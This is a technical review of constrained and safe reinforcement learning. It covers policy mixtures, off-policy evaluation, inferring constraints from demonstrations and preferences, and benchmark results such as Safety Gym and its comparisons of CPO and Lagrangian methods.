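The final mixture in the hand calculation meets the cost limit, but in a third of episodes the robot follows a policy with an expected cost of 0.5. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) calls this effect *error cancellation*, in which slack in some policies offsets violations by others.

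A mixture of policies can meet limits that none of the policies meets alone. *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a navigation task with limits of 11 steps and 0.5 risky steps per trip on average. One path takes 12 steps and avoids the risky region, while another takes 10 steps, one of them risky. Neither path meets both limits, but choosing between them by coin toss on each trip meets both exactly on average.

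If each robot draws a new policy for every trip, all robots have the same expected cost. If the operator instead draws one policy per robot and keeps it, the fleet still meets the limit on average, but some robots are permanently unsafe, and the fleet's average doesn't protect a customer who always deals with one of them.

Closeness to the expert can be misleading in the same way. If the expert always drives at 50 km/h, an equal mixture of a policy that drives at 30 km/h and one that drives at 70 km/h matches the expert's average speed, though neither policy drives like the expert.

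Converting the mixture into a single policy through its occupancy measure would not change the expected cost. The conversion is also difficult with neural networks, because averaging their weights doesn't average their behaviour.

The warehouse paper fixes this by counting only positive violations, replacing J_C − d with max(0, J_C − d), so a policy far below a limit can't offset one that exceeds it. The average violation can be close to zero only if most of the policies are individually close to meeting the limits, so the designer can select one of them and discard the rest. This requires at least one single policy that meets every limit. In the navigation task, no fixed path meets every limit, so the designer would need a policy that randomises between the paths, and that policy would enter the risky region just as often as the mixture.

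### Learning from logged data

ApproPO has to run each new policy, even an unsafe one, to measure its totals. Le and colleagues studied a setting where the learner can't run new policies. It has only a fixed record of what earlier policies did, such as logs from existing vehicles, and has to use it to find a policy that meets several cost limits. The earlier policies may have broken those limits.

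The method is again a repeated game that produces a mixed policy, but with a separate upper limit on each cost. In each round, it trains a policy on the logged data for the current multipliers, estimates the policy's costs, and raises the multipliers for costs over their limits. It stops when the mixture is nearly as good as a calculated bound on the best possible result.

The difficult part is estimating the costs of a policy that has never been run, which is known as *off-policy evaluation*. Le and colleagues introduced *fitted Q evaluation* for this:

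1. Start with an arbitrary function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future cost after taking action a in state s.
2. For every logged step from s to s′ with cost c, calculate the target c + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the new policy would choose in s′.
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average Q over the starting states, using the new policy's first action in each.

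If a logged step had no cost and the current Q predicts a future cost of 0.3 from the next state, the target at a discount factor of 0.99 is 0.297. The calculation uses the action the new policy would choose in the next state, even if the logged driver did something else there.

This works only if the logs contain enough examples of what the new policy would do. The error bound includes a factor for how much more often new policies might visit a state and action than the logs do. If a policy would enter a junction that no logged vehicle entered, the factor is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Even with perfect coverage, the bound multiplies the regression error by about 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, so an error of 0.001 per prediction could become an error of 1 in the estimated total.

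The experiments went much better than this worst case. The first used an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes in it. The learner had 5,000 recorded trips from a poor policy and a limit of 0.1 on the probability of falling in. The learned mixture always met the limit in tests and reached the goal about as often as a policy trained by trial and error without a limit.

The second was a simulated racing car controlled using only camera images. The data came from about 1,500 recorded drives, and the two limits covered braking and distance from the centre of the lane. Each limit was set at 75% of the level of a policy trained without limits. The mixture broke the braking limit in a few early rounds, then met both limits while driving about as well as the policy trained without them. Le and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed penalties. Only about 10% of those policies met both limits, and with one of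 the two learning methods none did.

The individual policies in the racing mixture also almost always met the limits, so averaging does not always hide violations. Le and colleagues suggest deploying the single policy with the best estimated results. Its safety then depends on how accurate one estimate is, and picking the best of many estimates tends to favour ones that are too optimistic.

On the racing task, fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate than the alternatives. One alternative, importance sampling, weights each recorded drive by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. If the new policy has no randomness, a drive gets zero weight when the policy would have acted differently at even one step, and these drives had up to 469 steps. The estimated cost was therefore usually zero, which would make almost any policy look safe.

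### Storing fewer policies

Storing a mixture of hundreds of neural networks takes a lot of memory. Cai and colleagues reduce the memory needed by choosing the probabilities more carefully. If a point in m dimensions is an average of many others, it is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of them. With two measurements, three policies are therefore enough, however many the algorithm has trained.

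Their method finds the point of the set nearest to the current mixture's totals and trains a policy for the direction from that point to the totals. It then recalculates all the probabilities to bring the mixture's totals as close as possible to that same point, and deletes any policy whose probability falls to zero. They prove that any method limited to deterministic policies sometimes needs at least m + 1 of them.

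On the navigation task, this method stored about two policies at a time, at most a tenth as many as ApproPO. It also came closer to the set in the same number of rounds. Its worst-case number of rounds is of the same order as ApproPO's, although the published rate looks faster because error is defined as half the *squared* distance.

The method can also progress slowly. If it started from the fast route in the hand calculation, it would lower that route's share to 48%, then 46.4%, then 45.1%, approaching the limit of 40% without reaching it. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, it made no visible progress for about 100 rounds before it found a useful new policy.

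### Using fewer episodes

For a robot in the real world, the number of episodes usually matters more than the number of stored policies. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, reduce the number of episodes needed by learning the transition probabilities and planning with them. Their algorithm, ConRL, explores by overestimating the reward of rarely tried actions and underestimating how much they count toward the limits, which makes the planner more likely to choose them.

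Over ten runs, ConRL needed far fewer episodes than ApproPO and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and had a much lower total cost during training. The tasks were the rover grid and one where the agent pushes a box to a goal while keeping it out of corners. Both are small enough to store a separate estimate for every state and action, which favours a method that learns a model, as ConRL does.

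Underestimating the cost of unfamiliar actions leads the robot to try actions that may be dangerous, but the total cost was lower because learning finished sooner. Brantley and colleagues acknowledge that exploration will sometimes break the limits and suggest starting from previously collected data when a violation could injure someone.

A second version of ConRL sets a budget for the whole of training, such as 50 crashes in 1,000 episodes. It uses a slightly lower limit to leave room for errors, and with high probability it stays within the budget. But this guarantee requires a budget larger than the algorithm's worst-case learning error, so it doesn't cover a budget of only one or two crashes.

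Miryoosefi and Jin separate exploration from the limits. In their *reward-free* approach, the agent first explores without any reward or cost, until it knows the transition probabilities well enough to plan for every direction λ. The game then runs mostly on this learned model, with one real episode per round to estimate the totals. When there are only a few measurements, the leading term in their bound on the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of states, while ConRL's grows with the square of that number, ignoring logarithms.

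If the designer later changes the limits or the expert, the agent can plan again without repeating the exploration. However, nothing discourages the agent from hitting rocks during exploration. The result is still a mixture of policies with equal probabilities, so individual policies may break the limits.

*Double Duality* (2024) extends multiplier methods to curved limits on how often a policy visits each state and action, including limits on distance from an expert. Its total violation over T episodes grows in proportion to √T, so the average violation per episode shrinks. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), ApproPO and several related algorithms have to list every constraint separately, which is impractical when a designer wants a fairness limit for every combination of age, sex and income. The paper gives algorithms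 that only need to find the most violated constraint.

### Returning a single policy

When the transition probabilities are known, the designer can avoid the mixture. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, express closeness to an expert as a ball around the expert's occupancy measure. Their algorithm alternates between finding a good policy that stays near the previous solution and moving the resulting occupancy measure to the nearest point that meets the limits. The results of the two steps converge to the same point, which gives one ordinary policy that meets the limits on its own.

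The algorithm took about 10 seconds to solve a random problem with 5,000 states, ten actions per state and a ball constraint. In the version where each action could lead to relatively few states, two general-purpose solvers took 97 and 186 seconds and found slightly better solutions. The centres of the balls were randomly generated, so these tests didn't use a real expert either.

When no policy can meet the limits, the algorithm still finds a policy that comes as close to them as possible, along with the smallest shift of the target set that would make the problem solvable. In a grid test with a very strict limit on collisions and a requirement to reach the goal, the agent mostly stayed away from the obstacles and did not head for the goal. It still moved toward the goal if it happened to end up nearby.

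## Using an expert and a safety limit together

A designer may want a robot to behave like a human expert and also to meet a safety limit. Suppose the expert causes 0.5 collisions per episode, and the robot's collision rate has to stay within 0.2 of the expert's. The robot's rate must then be between 0.3 and 0.7, so no policy can also meet a safety limit of 0.2 collisions per episode.

### How the conflict appears in training

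With adjustable penalties, each requirement has its own multiplier. At a step size of 1, the safety multiplier λ changes by J_C − 0.2 each round, and the multiplier ν for staying near the expert changes by 0.3 − J_C. These changes add up to 0.1 whatever J_C is, so the sum of the multipliers grows without end and is at least 100 after 1,000 rounds.

The robot's behaviour may still look settled. It loses λ and gains ν for each collision, so only the difference between the multipliers affects its behaviour. That difference stops changing at J_C = 0.25 collisions per episode, where J_C − 0.2 equals 0.3 − J_C. The robot then breaks both limits by 0.05, so both multipliers keep rising while J_C stays flat. This pattern is a sign that the limits are incompatible.

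A designer can often find the conflict before training. For a single feature, comparing the two permitted ranges is enough. For a distance between whole occupancy measures, ½ Σ |x(s,a) − x_E(s,a)|, if the cost at each step lies between 0 and 1, the permitted distance must be at least the gap between the expert's cost and the safety limit, here 0.3. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a suitable policy exists.

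### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to drop collisions from the features that the robot has to match, but the remaining features can cause the same conflict. If the expert collides with things because it drives at top speed, a robot that has to match that speed may be unable to avoid collisions.

Another option is to make closeness one-sided, as in Syed and Schapire's method, so that the robot may cause at most 0.2 more collisions than the expert but any number fewer. Every policy that meets the safety limit then satisfies the closeness requirement for collisions.

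The designer can also widen the permitted distance during training until some policy satisfies both limits, or rank safety first and find the safe policy closest to the expert. In the example, both approaches lead to a distance of 0.3 and exactly 0.2 collisions per episode. The robot would have to cause those collisions even if it could earn a higher return with none. These two approaches therefore suit measures such as KL divergence, where the designer can't leave collisions out of the comparison or limit them in only one direction.

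### Checking each policy against a formal requirement

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) puts safety first. Its motivating example shows that feature matching can make a learner far less safe than its expert. In an 8-by-8 grid where 20% of moves are random, the expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was given 10,000 demonstrations that all reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell, but it learned a policy with an 82.6% chance of entering one. The inferred reward was high at the goal but almost the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours.

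Their remedy is to state the safety requirement in a formal language for probabilities, for example "the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 5%". Given the transition probabilities, a program called a *model checker* can calculate whether a policy satisfies it. The search also uses a weight k, which sets how much the learner imitates the expert and how much it avoids known failures:

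1. Start with a safe policy, such as staying in the first cell, and set k to 1, which means pure feature matching.
2. Choose reward weights for the current k, train a policy for them, and check it.
3. If the policy is safe and close enough to the expert, return it. If it is safe but not close enough, store it, record the current k as a lower bound, and set k back to 1.
4. If the policy is unsafe, find a *counterexample*, a small set of unsafe trajectories whose total probability exceeds the limit. Add it to the known failures and move k halfway towards the lower bound.
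5. When k has almost reached the lower bound, return the stored safe policy that is closest to the expert.

For example, if the policies for k = 1 and k = 0.5 are unsafe and the one for k = 0.25 is safe, the search tries 1 again and then 0.625. The returned policy always satisfies the requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. If no policy is both safe and close enough, the algorithm returns a safe policy that is not close enough. In the worst case, this is the starting policy, which may keep the robot from ever moving.

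In the grid, with the limit set at 5%, the learned policy had a 4.2% chance of entering an unsafe cell. Zhou and Li also tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The system was unsafe if the cart was far from the centre and the pole leaned more than 20 degrees towards that same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe and lasted the full 200 steps.

| Limit on the unsafe probability | Unsafe probability | Average steps balanced |
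|---|---|---|
| None (feature matching) | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

The policy found for the 10% limit also satisfies the 30% limit, and it balanced the pole longer than the policy found for the 30% limit. The method therefore guarantees a safe policy but may miss better ones. The guarantee also depends on the transition probabilities, which Zhou and Li had to estimate from sampled data in this task. In a third task, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the car could not reach the top in time under a 20% limit.

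### Widening the distance during training

Like linear programming, model checking needs a manageable list of states. SPACE, the algorithm that Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, works with neural networks. It starts from a *baseline policy*, which may come from demonstrations and may be unsafe. Each update has three steps:

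1. Improve the return with an ordinary trust-region step.
2. Move to the nearest policy whose discounted KL divergence from the baseline is predicted to be at most h_D.
3. Move to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the safety limit.

Because the safety projection comes last, the safety limit takes priority if no policy satisfies both. In the collision example, the second step would raise the collision rate to 0.3 and the third would lower it to 0.2 again, at every update. SPACE avoids this by widening the permitted distance whenever the cost has risen or the return has fallen since the previous update:

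h_D ← h_D + v(J_C − d)²

With v = 1, the distance grows by 0.09 when the robot causes 0.5 collisions per episode, and by 0.01 when it causes 0.3. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase of this form makes the two permitted regions overlap. The rule never reduces the distance, so a poor stretch of training permanently allows the robot to stray further from the expert. If the cost is exactly at the limit, the rule adds nothing, even when the return is falling.

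SPACE was tested on five tasks: two with simulated robots, two in traffic control, and a car race in which the brakes could be used at most five times. On average, it had 10 times fewer violations and 40% more reward than the alternatives, and it was the only method to meet the limit on every task. In the race, the baseline came from a human player's recordings and earned very little reward. The learner moved closer to the baseline at first, then further away as it became the better driver. On the circle task, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward as a version with a fixed h_D.

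A baseline policy can be useful even if it is unsafe. In another test, Yang and colleagues compared a cautious baseline that earned little reward with an unsafe one that earned more. SPACE met the safety limit with both. It progressed faster early in training with the unsafe baseline, and faster later with the cautious one.

The comparison with penalties is less convincing. Most of the alternatives subtracted the distance, with a weight of 1, from the reward, so a better-chosen weight might have narrowed the gap. Some versions were supposed to reduce this weight over time by raising it to a power between 0 and 1 at each update, but taken literally, that formula leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. The theory also doesn't guarantee that h_D will grow enough for the permitted region to include the best safe policy. Yang and colleagues suggest running SPACE again with the learned policy as the new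 baseline.

### Inferring a limit that nobody has written

SPACE and Zhou and Li's method both need a written safety requirement, but sometimes the only evidence of the requirement is the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the shortest route crosses a lower bridge. The expert takes a longer route over an upper bridge because a lion is on the lower one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, but an agent that knows the reward can infer from the detour that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

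Their method represents the unknown constraint as a classifier ζ(s,a), a neural network whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward while rarely doing anything that the classifier forbids, using an adjustable multiplier.
2. Run the policy to collect trajectories.
3. Adjust the classifier to raise log ζ for the expert's state-action pairs and lower it for the policy's.

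In the first round, the policy takes the lower bridge. Since the expert never does, the classifier's output for that bridge falls, which pushes the next policy toward another route. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two adjustments in the third step cancel out. Training a policy in every round is slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse each batch of trajectories for several classifier updates. They reweight the trajectories to account for the changed classifier and stop when the KL divergence becomes too large.

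The experiments used two simulated robots that earned reward for covering distance. Going backwards was easier, but in the real environment the robots were not allowed to go more than 3 units back. The learned policies matched the expert's performance, as did a version of Ho and Ermon's imitation method that also used the known reward.

Anwar and colleagues took the constraints each method had learned from the four-legged Ant robot and applied them to a point-shaped robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Both new robots performed at expert level with the inferred constraint. With the imitation method's classifier, they committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, probably because the classifier ruled out too many safe actions. A well-inferred constraint can therefore be reused on a robot that couldn't copy the expert's movements.

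### Why many constraints fit the same demonstrations

The classifier update comes from a model in which the expert chooses each permitted trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return). Suppose the lower bridge gives a return of −10, the upper bridge −12, and a distant third bridge −16. The expert takes the upper bridge in all ten demonstrations.

| Forbidden bridges | Probability of the ten demonstrations |
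|---|---|
| None | 0.0000000006 |
| Lower | 0.83 |
| Lower and distant | 1 |

The evidence that the lower bridge is forbidden is overwhelming. But the demonstrations are most likely if the distant bridge is forbidden too, even though the expert had no reason to use it. Forbidding something the expert never did can't make the demonstrations less likely. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the classifier towards permitting everything. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data.

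That preference for few constraints is a convention that favours the least cautious explanation. For example, the distant bridge may also have a lion on it, but the agent would still cross there if a flood closed the upper bridge.

The model also assumes that the expert is safe and nearly optimal. If the expert took the upper bridge only out of habit, the agent would still conclude that the lower one was forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) similarly conjectures that, given a suboptimal expert, its own method would learn whatever constraint makes the demonstrations look optimal. An unsafe expert causes the opposite error, because the model treats a demonstration as impossible if it contains anything forbidden. If the expert causes 0.5 collisions per episode, the agent will conclude that collisions are permitted.

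Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods assume a known reward. Even a known constraint may not be enough to recover the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, where the expert is allowed to take the second at most 75% of the time. The second action earns a reward 2 higher than the first, so without the limit the expert would take it 88% of the time. With the limit, the expert takes it 75% of the time, and would do the same if the difference in reward were 1.1 or 100.

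Demonstrations of several tasks can narrow the possibilities, because an expert whose goal lies beyond the distant bridge would cross it if it were safe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a multi-task method with a separate known reward for each task. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does not assume that the rewards are known. It groups demonstrations with similar preferences and learns a reward for each group, along with constraints that all the groups share. If a hurried driver and a relaxed one both avoid the same road, a constraint is a more likely explanation than preference.

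### Adding examples of unsafe behaviour

Examples of failure provide more direct evidence. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) train a neural network on both positive and negative examples. An action is a positive example if the agent can still recover afterwards, and a negative one if failure has become inevitable, such as accelerating when it is already too late to brake. For each state, the network outputs several linear limits on the action. It is trained to make positive examples satisfy all of these limits and negative examples violate at least one. The examples don't have to come from a good driver, but they must include failures, which Pham and colleagues produced by reinforcement learning in simulation.

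Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that most earlier methods explore by trial and error and may break the unknown constraint while learning it. Their method instead uses safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves, then uses the model to find nearby trajectories that would earn more reward. Since the expert didn't take these trajectories, the method treats them as unsafe and uses them as negative examples. It also uses the mathematical conditions for a locally best trajectory. If a small change would raise the reward and the expert doesn't make it, a constraint must be blocking that change.

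In simulation, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, and the resulting policies were safer. But it relies heavily on the expert's skill, because it labels a better route as unsafe if the expert overlooked it. The motion model may also be wrong in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

### Learning safe behaviour without recovering the limit

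A designer who only needs one robot to do one task safely may not need to recover the constraint. In a marble game tested by Papadopoulos and Vouros, inverse constrained reinforcement learning produced many violations, which they attribute to its classifier. The demonstrations passed a forbidden circle on either side, and the policy trained with the classifier steered between the two routes, through the circle. When the demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides, their own method, which limits the distance from the expert, averaged 0.025 violations per game and earned more reward than the demonstrator.

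Papadopoulos and Vouros's next method, SafeQIL, changes the reward instead of limiting a distance (*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, 2026). It trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The learner receives the task reward in familiar states and the logarithm of this probability in unfamiliar ones. The logarithm is −0.7 at a probability of 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The method also discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above what the expert achieved from a similar demonstrated state. This makes the learner less likely to leave familiar states for a large predicted reward, and gives it a reason to return if it does.

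Each of the four simulated tasks has 40 recorded human demonstrations. Each cell of the table shows the average reward, then the average cost. For inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the cell shows results from whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

| Task | No constraint | Inverse constrained RL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
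| Point robot, circling | 58.8 / 392.2 | 8.2 / 34.1 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −15.8 / 145.9 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car, pushing an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | 1.2 / 178.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had the lowest cost of the three learners on every task. However, the human had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. The results varied widely between the three training runs. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, larger than the average. With its other setting, inverse constrained reinforcement learning had a cost of 62.6 on the goal task, about the same as its underlying algorithm without any constraint. With this many demonstrations, perfectly safe examples did not produce a safe learner, so designers should write the limit down when they can.

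### Inferring a limit from comparisons

People who can't state a limit or demonstrate the task may still be able to judge the robot's behaviour. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from two kinds of answer: which of two trajectories is safer, and whether each one is safe enough. The standard approach is the Bradley–Terry model. If C₁ and C₂ are the estimated total costs of two trajectories, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

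1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

Training adjusts the cost function to fit the answers, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

This model's weakness is that comparisons give the order of the costs but not how far apart they are. Suppose eight of ten episodes have a true cost of 10 and the other two have a cost of 100, while the unstated limit on the average is 20. The true average is 28, which breaks the limit. A learned cost of −1 for each safe episode and 3.5 for each unsafe one ranks the episodes correctly and puts each on the right side of zero. But the average learned cost is −0.1, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Li and colleagues argue that such errors are common because one collision often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs.

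Their remedy is a *dead zone*, which pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. If this raises the cost of the unsafe episodes in the example from 3.5 to 4.5, the average cost becomes 0.1 and the violation is visible. During policy training, they collect some new labels and adjust δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

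The table shows the true average cost on three navigation tasks over five runs. All the methods enforced the limit with an adjustable multiplier.

| Task | Limit | True cost function known | Standard model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Pushing | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks, while the dead zone kept the average below it. The reward was close to what the robot earned with the true cost function, except on the pushing task, where it was 3.2 instead of 4.8. A dead zone of δ = 0.1 was too small to correct the error, and δ = 2 made the robot too cautious. Li and colleagues assume that people answer without mistakes. If people overlook some near misses and label those episodes safe, the learned limit will be too loose, and adjusting δ to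 match their labels will not correct it.

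## Testing whether the limits hold and whether they beat fixed penalties

None of the enforcement methods guarantees, at practical settings, that a neural network policy meets its limit, so researchers have to run the policy and measure whether it does. Most use roughly the method that Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 with Safety Gym, their set of simulated robot tasks.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the limit, the cost signal and the number of training steps in advance.
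2. Train the policy several times from different random seeds, rearranging the surroundings at the start of every episode.
3. Record the cost of every training step.
4. Freeze the final policy from each seed, run it on new episodes, and measure its average return and its average undiscounted cost.
5. Divide the total cost of training by the number of training steps. The result is the *cost rate*.

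Random layouts stop a robot from memorising one safe path. Safety Gym draws layouts from a continuous range, so practically every test layout is new, but the test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts. A policy that meets its limit in these tests may break it in a more crowded room, so the test layouts should resemble the places where the robot will work.

Final return and final cost need to be judged together, because a policy can earn a high return by ignoring the limit or keep its cost low by standing still. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, and compare returns and cost rates only among those that meet it. Taken literally, this rule ranks a motionless robot above one that finishes the task at a cost of 25.5 when the limit is 25.

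A difference of 0.5 is usually well within the sampling error. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, runs each final policy for 128 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, which is plausible when most episodes have little or no cost and a few have a high one, the average over 128 episodes has a standard error of 3.5. A measured cost of 22 then doesn't establish that the true average is below 25.

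More episodes don't reduce the differences between seeds. Suppose the final policies' average costs have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 5 across seeds. The usual 95% interval for the mean runs from about 10 to 34 with three seeds, and from about 18 to 26 with ten. Tomilin and colleagues found that their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and chose ten for most experiments.

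The average final cost also hides rare bad episodes, so some researchers report percentiles as well. Mani and colleagues give the 95th percentile of episode cost for a simulated four-legged robot but the 80th for a two-legged one, because the two-legged robot's 95th percentile stayed near one fall per episode. At least about one in twenty of its episodes still ended in a fall, which the 80th percentile doesn't show.

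The cost rate reflects how much harm was done during training, but not when it happened. In the table, three training runs of 10 million steps have the same cost rate. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a rate of 0.025 per step.

| Cost per episode during training | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 25 | 0.025 |
| Alternates between 0 and 50 | 0 or 50 | 0.025 |
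| 100 for the first fifth of training, then 6.25 | 6.25 | 0.025 |

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can't distinguish a steady run from one that fluctuates. They prefer it to the total cost because it lets them compare runs of different lengths, but early harm raises the rate less in a longer run. If the third run continued to 20 million steps, its cost rate would fall to 0.016 while its unsafe steps rose from 250,000 to 312,500. The total is more relevant for a robot that learns among people.

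Girstl and colleagues combine task success and safety in the *safe goal count*, the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal without exceeding its cost budget. An agent can't raise this count by standing still or by ignoring the limit. But the count doesn't distinguish an episode just over the budget from one far over it.

### The Safety Gym results

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be set one of three tasks, which are reaching goals, pressing buttons, and pushing a box. Combining the robots and tasks with two levels of crowding gives 18 environments with constraints. Another nine have no hazards and test whether a robot can learn the task at all.

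The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a marked danger area, touching a fragile vase or pressing the wrong button. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode. They trained each method with three seeds, for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo.

They report all scores relative to PPO without a limit. Return and cost rate are simple ratios. Violation is the final cost in excess of 25, divided by PPO's excess. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

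| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

If PPO has a cost of 100 in some environment, CPO's score of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 69, and TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.018 to about 26. A run below the limit scores zero rather than a negative number, so a method has a small positive score if some of its runs end slightly above the limit and others slightly below it. The two Lagrangian methods, which use an adjustable multiplier, therefore more or less held the limit, while CPO did not.

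Keeping to the limit reduced return by 76% for PPO-Lagrangian compared with PPO, and by 70% for TRPO-Lagrangian compared with TRPO. The losses varied greatly between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 39% of TRPO's return with Point but only 8% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned practically nothing with Doggo. Doggo learned to walk well without a limit, but none of the constrained methods taught it to walk safely. CPO's violation with Doggo was 1.065, worse than that of PPO, which ignores cost.

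Some of these losses are unavoidable under the safety limit, and some are due to weak algorithms. The two can't be separated exactly because nobody knows the highest return possible within the limit. Later results, such as C-TRPO's higher return within the same limit, suggest that the algorithms caused a good part of the losses.

### Why CPO did worse than in 2017

In the original experiments by Achiam and colleagues, CPO stayed close to its limit throughout training, while a multiplier method overshot. Ray and colleagues say their results contradict this. In their experiments, CPO did worse during training too, with a cost rate about two and a half times those of the multiplier methods. Achiam was an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the algorithm probably doesn't explain the difference.

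Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks CPO had been tested on before. They also left out the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost. This probably hurt, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CPO came close to meeting the limit without the margin in 2017.

The number of episodes behind each update may also matter. In the 2017 gathering task, the point robot's batches of 50,000 steps contained more than 3,000 episodes of 15 steps each. The Safety Gym batches for Point and Car had 30,000 steps, or only 30 episodes of 1,000 steps each. CPO calculates its multiplier from the latest batch alone, so an error in the estimated cost directly affects the next update. A multiplier that changes gradually averages such errors over many batches. Neither paper tests this explanation.

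The tuning of the multiplier method also changed. In 2017, it used the better of two learning rates. In 2019, Ray and colleagues tuned every class of algorithm by hand, and they warn that their settings may not show any of them at its best. The reversal therefore reflects changes in both tasks and tuning.

### Safety-Gymnasium and newer benchmarks

Many recent studies use Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark that keeps the navigation tasks and adds robots that must run within a speed limit. CPO has not regained its lead there. In tests on four tasks, *SteinGate* found that the costs of CPO and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization stayed near or above the limit.

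The multiplier methods have not been reliable in every study either. In the same study, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit, whereas Ray and colleagues had found them fairly reliable. Hazra and colleagues tested their own method and eight other constrained methods on three groups of tasks. On the running tasks with the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, FOCOPS earned more reward than their method but struggled to find a policy within the limit. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, another set of simulated robots, most of the methods did not stay safe consistently.

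Papers regularly report better results from new algorithms. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares its method with seven others that handle constraints, on four goal-reaching tasks with five seeds. The new method had the lowest violation rate on three of the tasks. On the car task, its violation rate was 0.48%, compared with 6.56% for FRI, a method that also learns from data collected by earlier policies. Its return was 7% lower than FRI's (28.61 compared with 30.71).

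Such comparisons usually favour the new method, because its developers know it best and give it the most attention. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They tuned their own algorithm but ran the others at a software library's default settings, so the others might have done better with tuning. Mani and colleagues kept each existing algorithm's settings fixed and tuned the two settings that their modification adds. This isolates the effect of the modification, but also gives the modified version more chances to get a good result.

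Hazra and colleagues chose a different strength for their safety bonus on each group of tasks, using 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0. A designer using the method on a new task would first have to find the right strength, and the published curves don't account for the work that takes.

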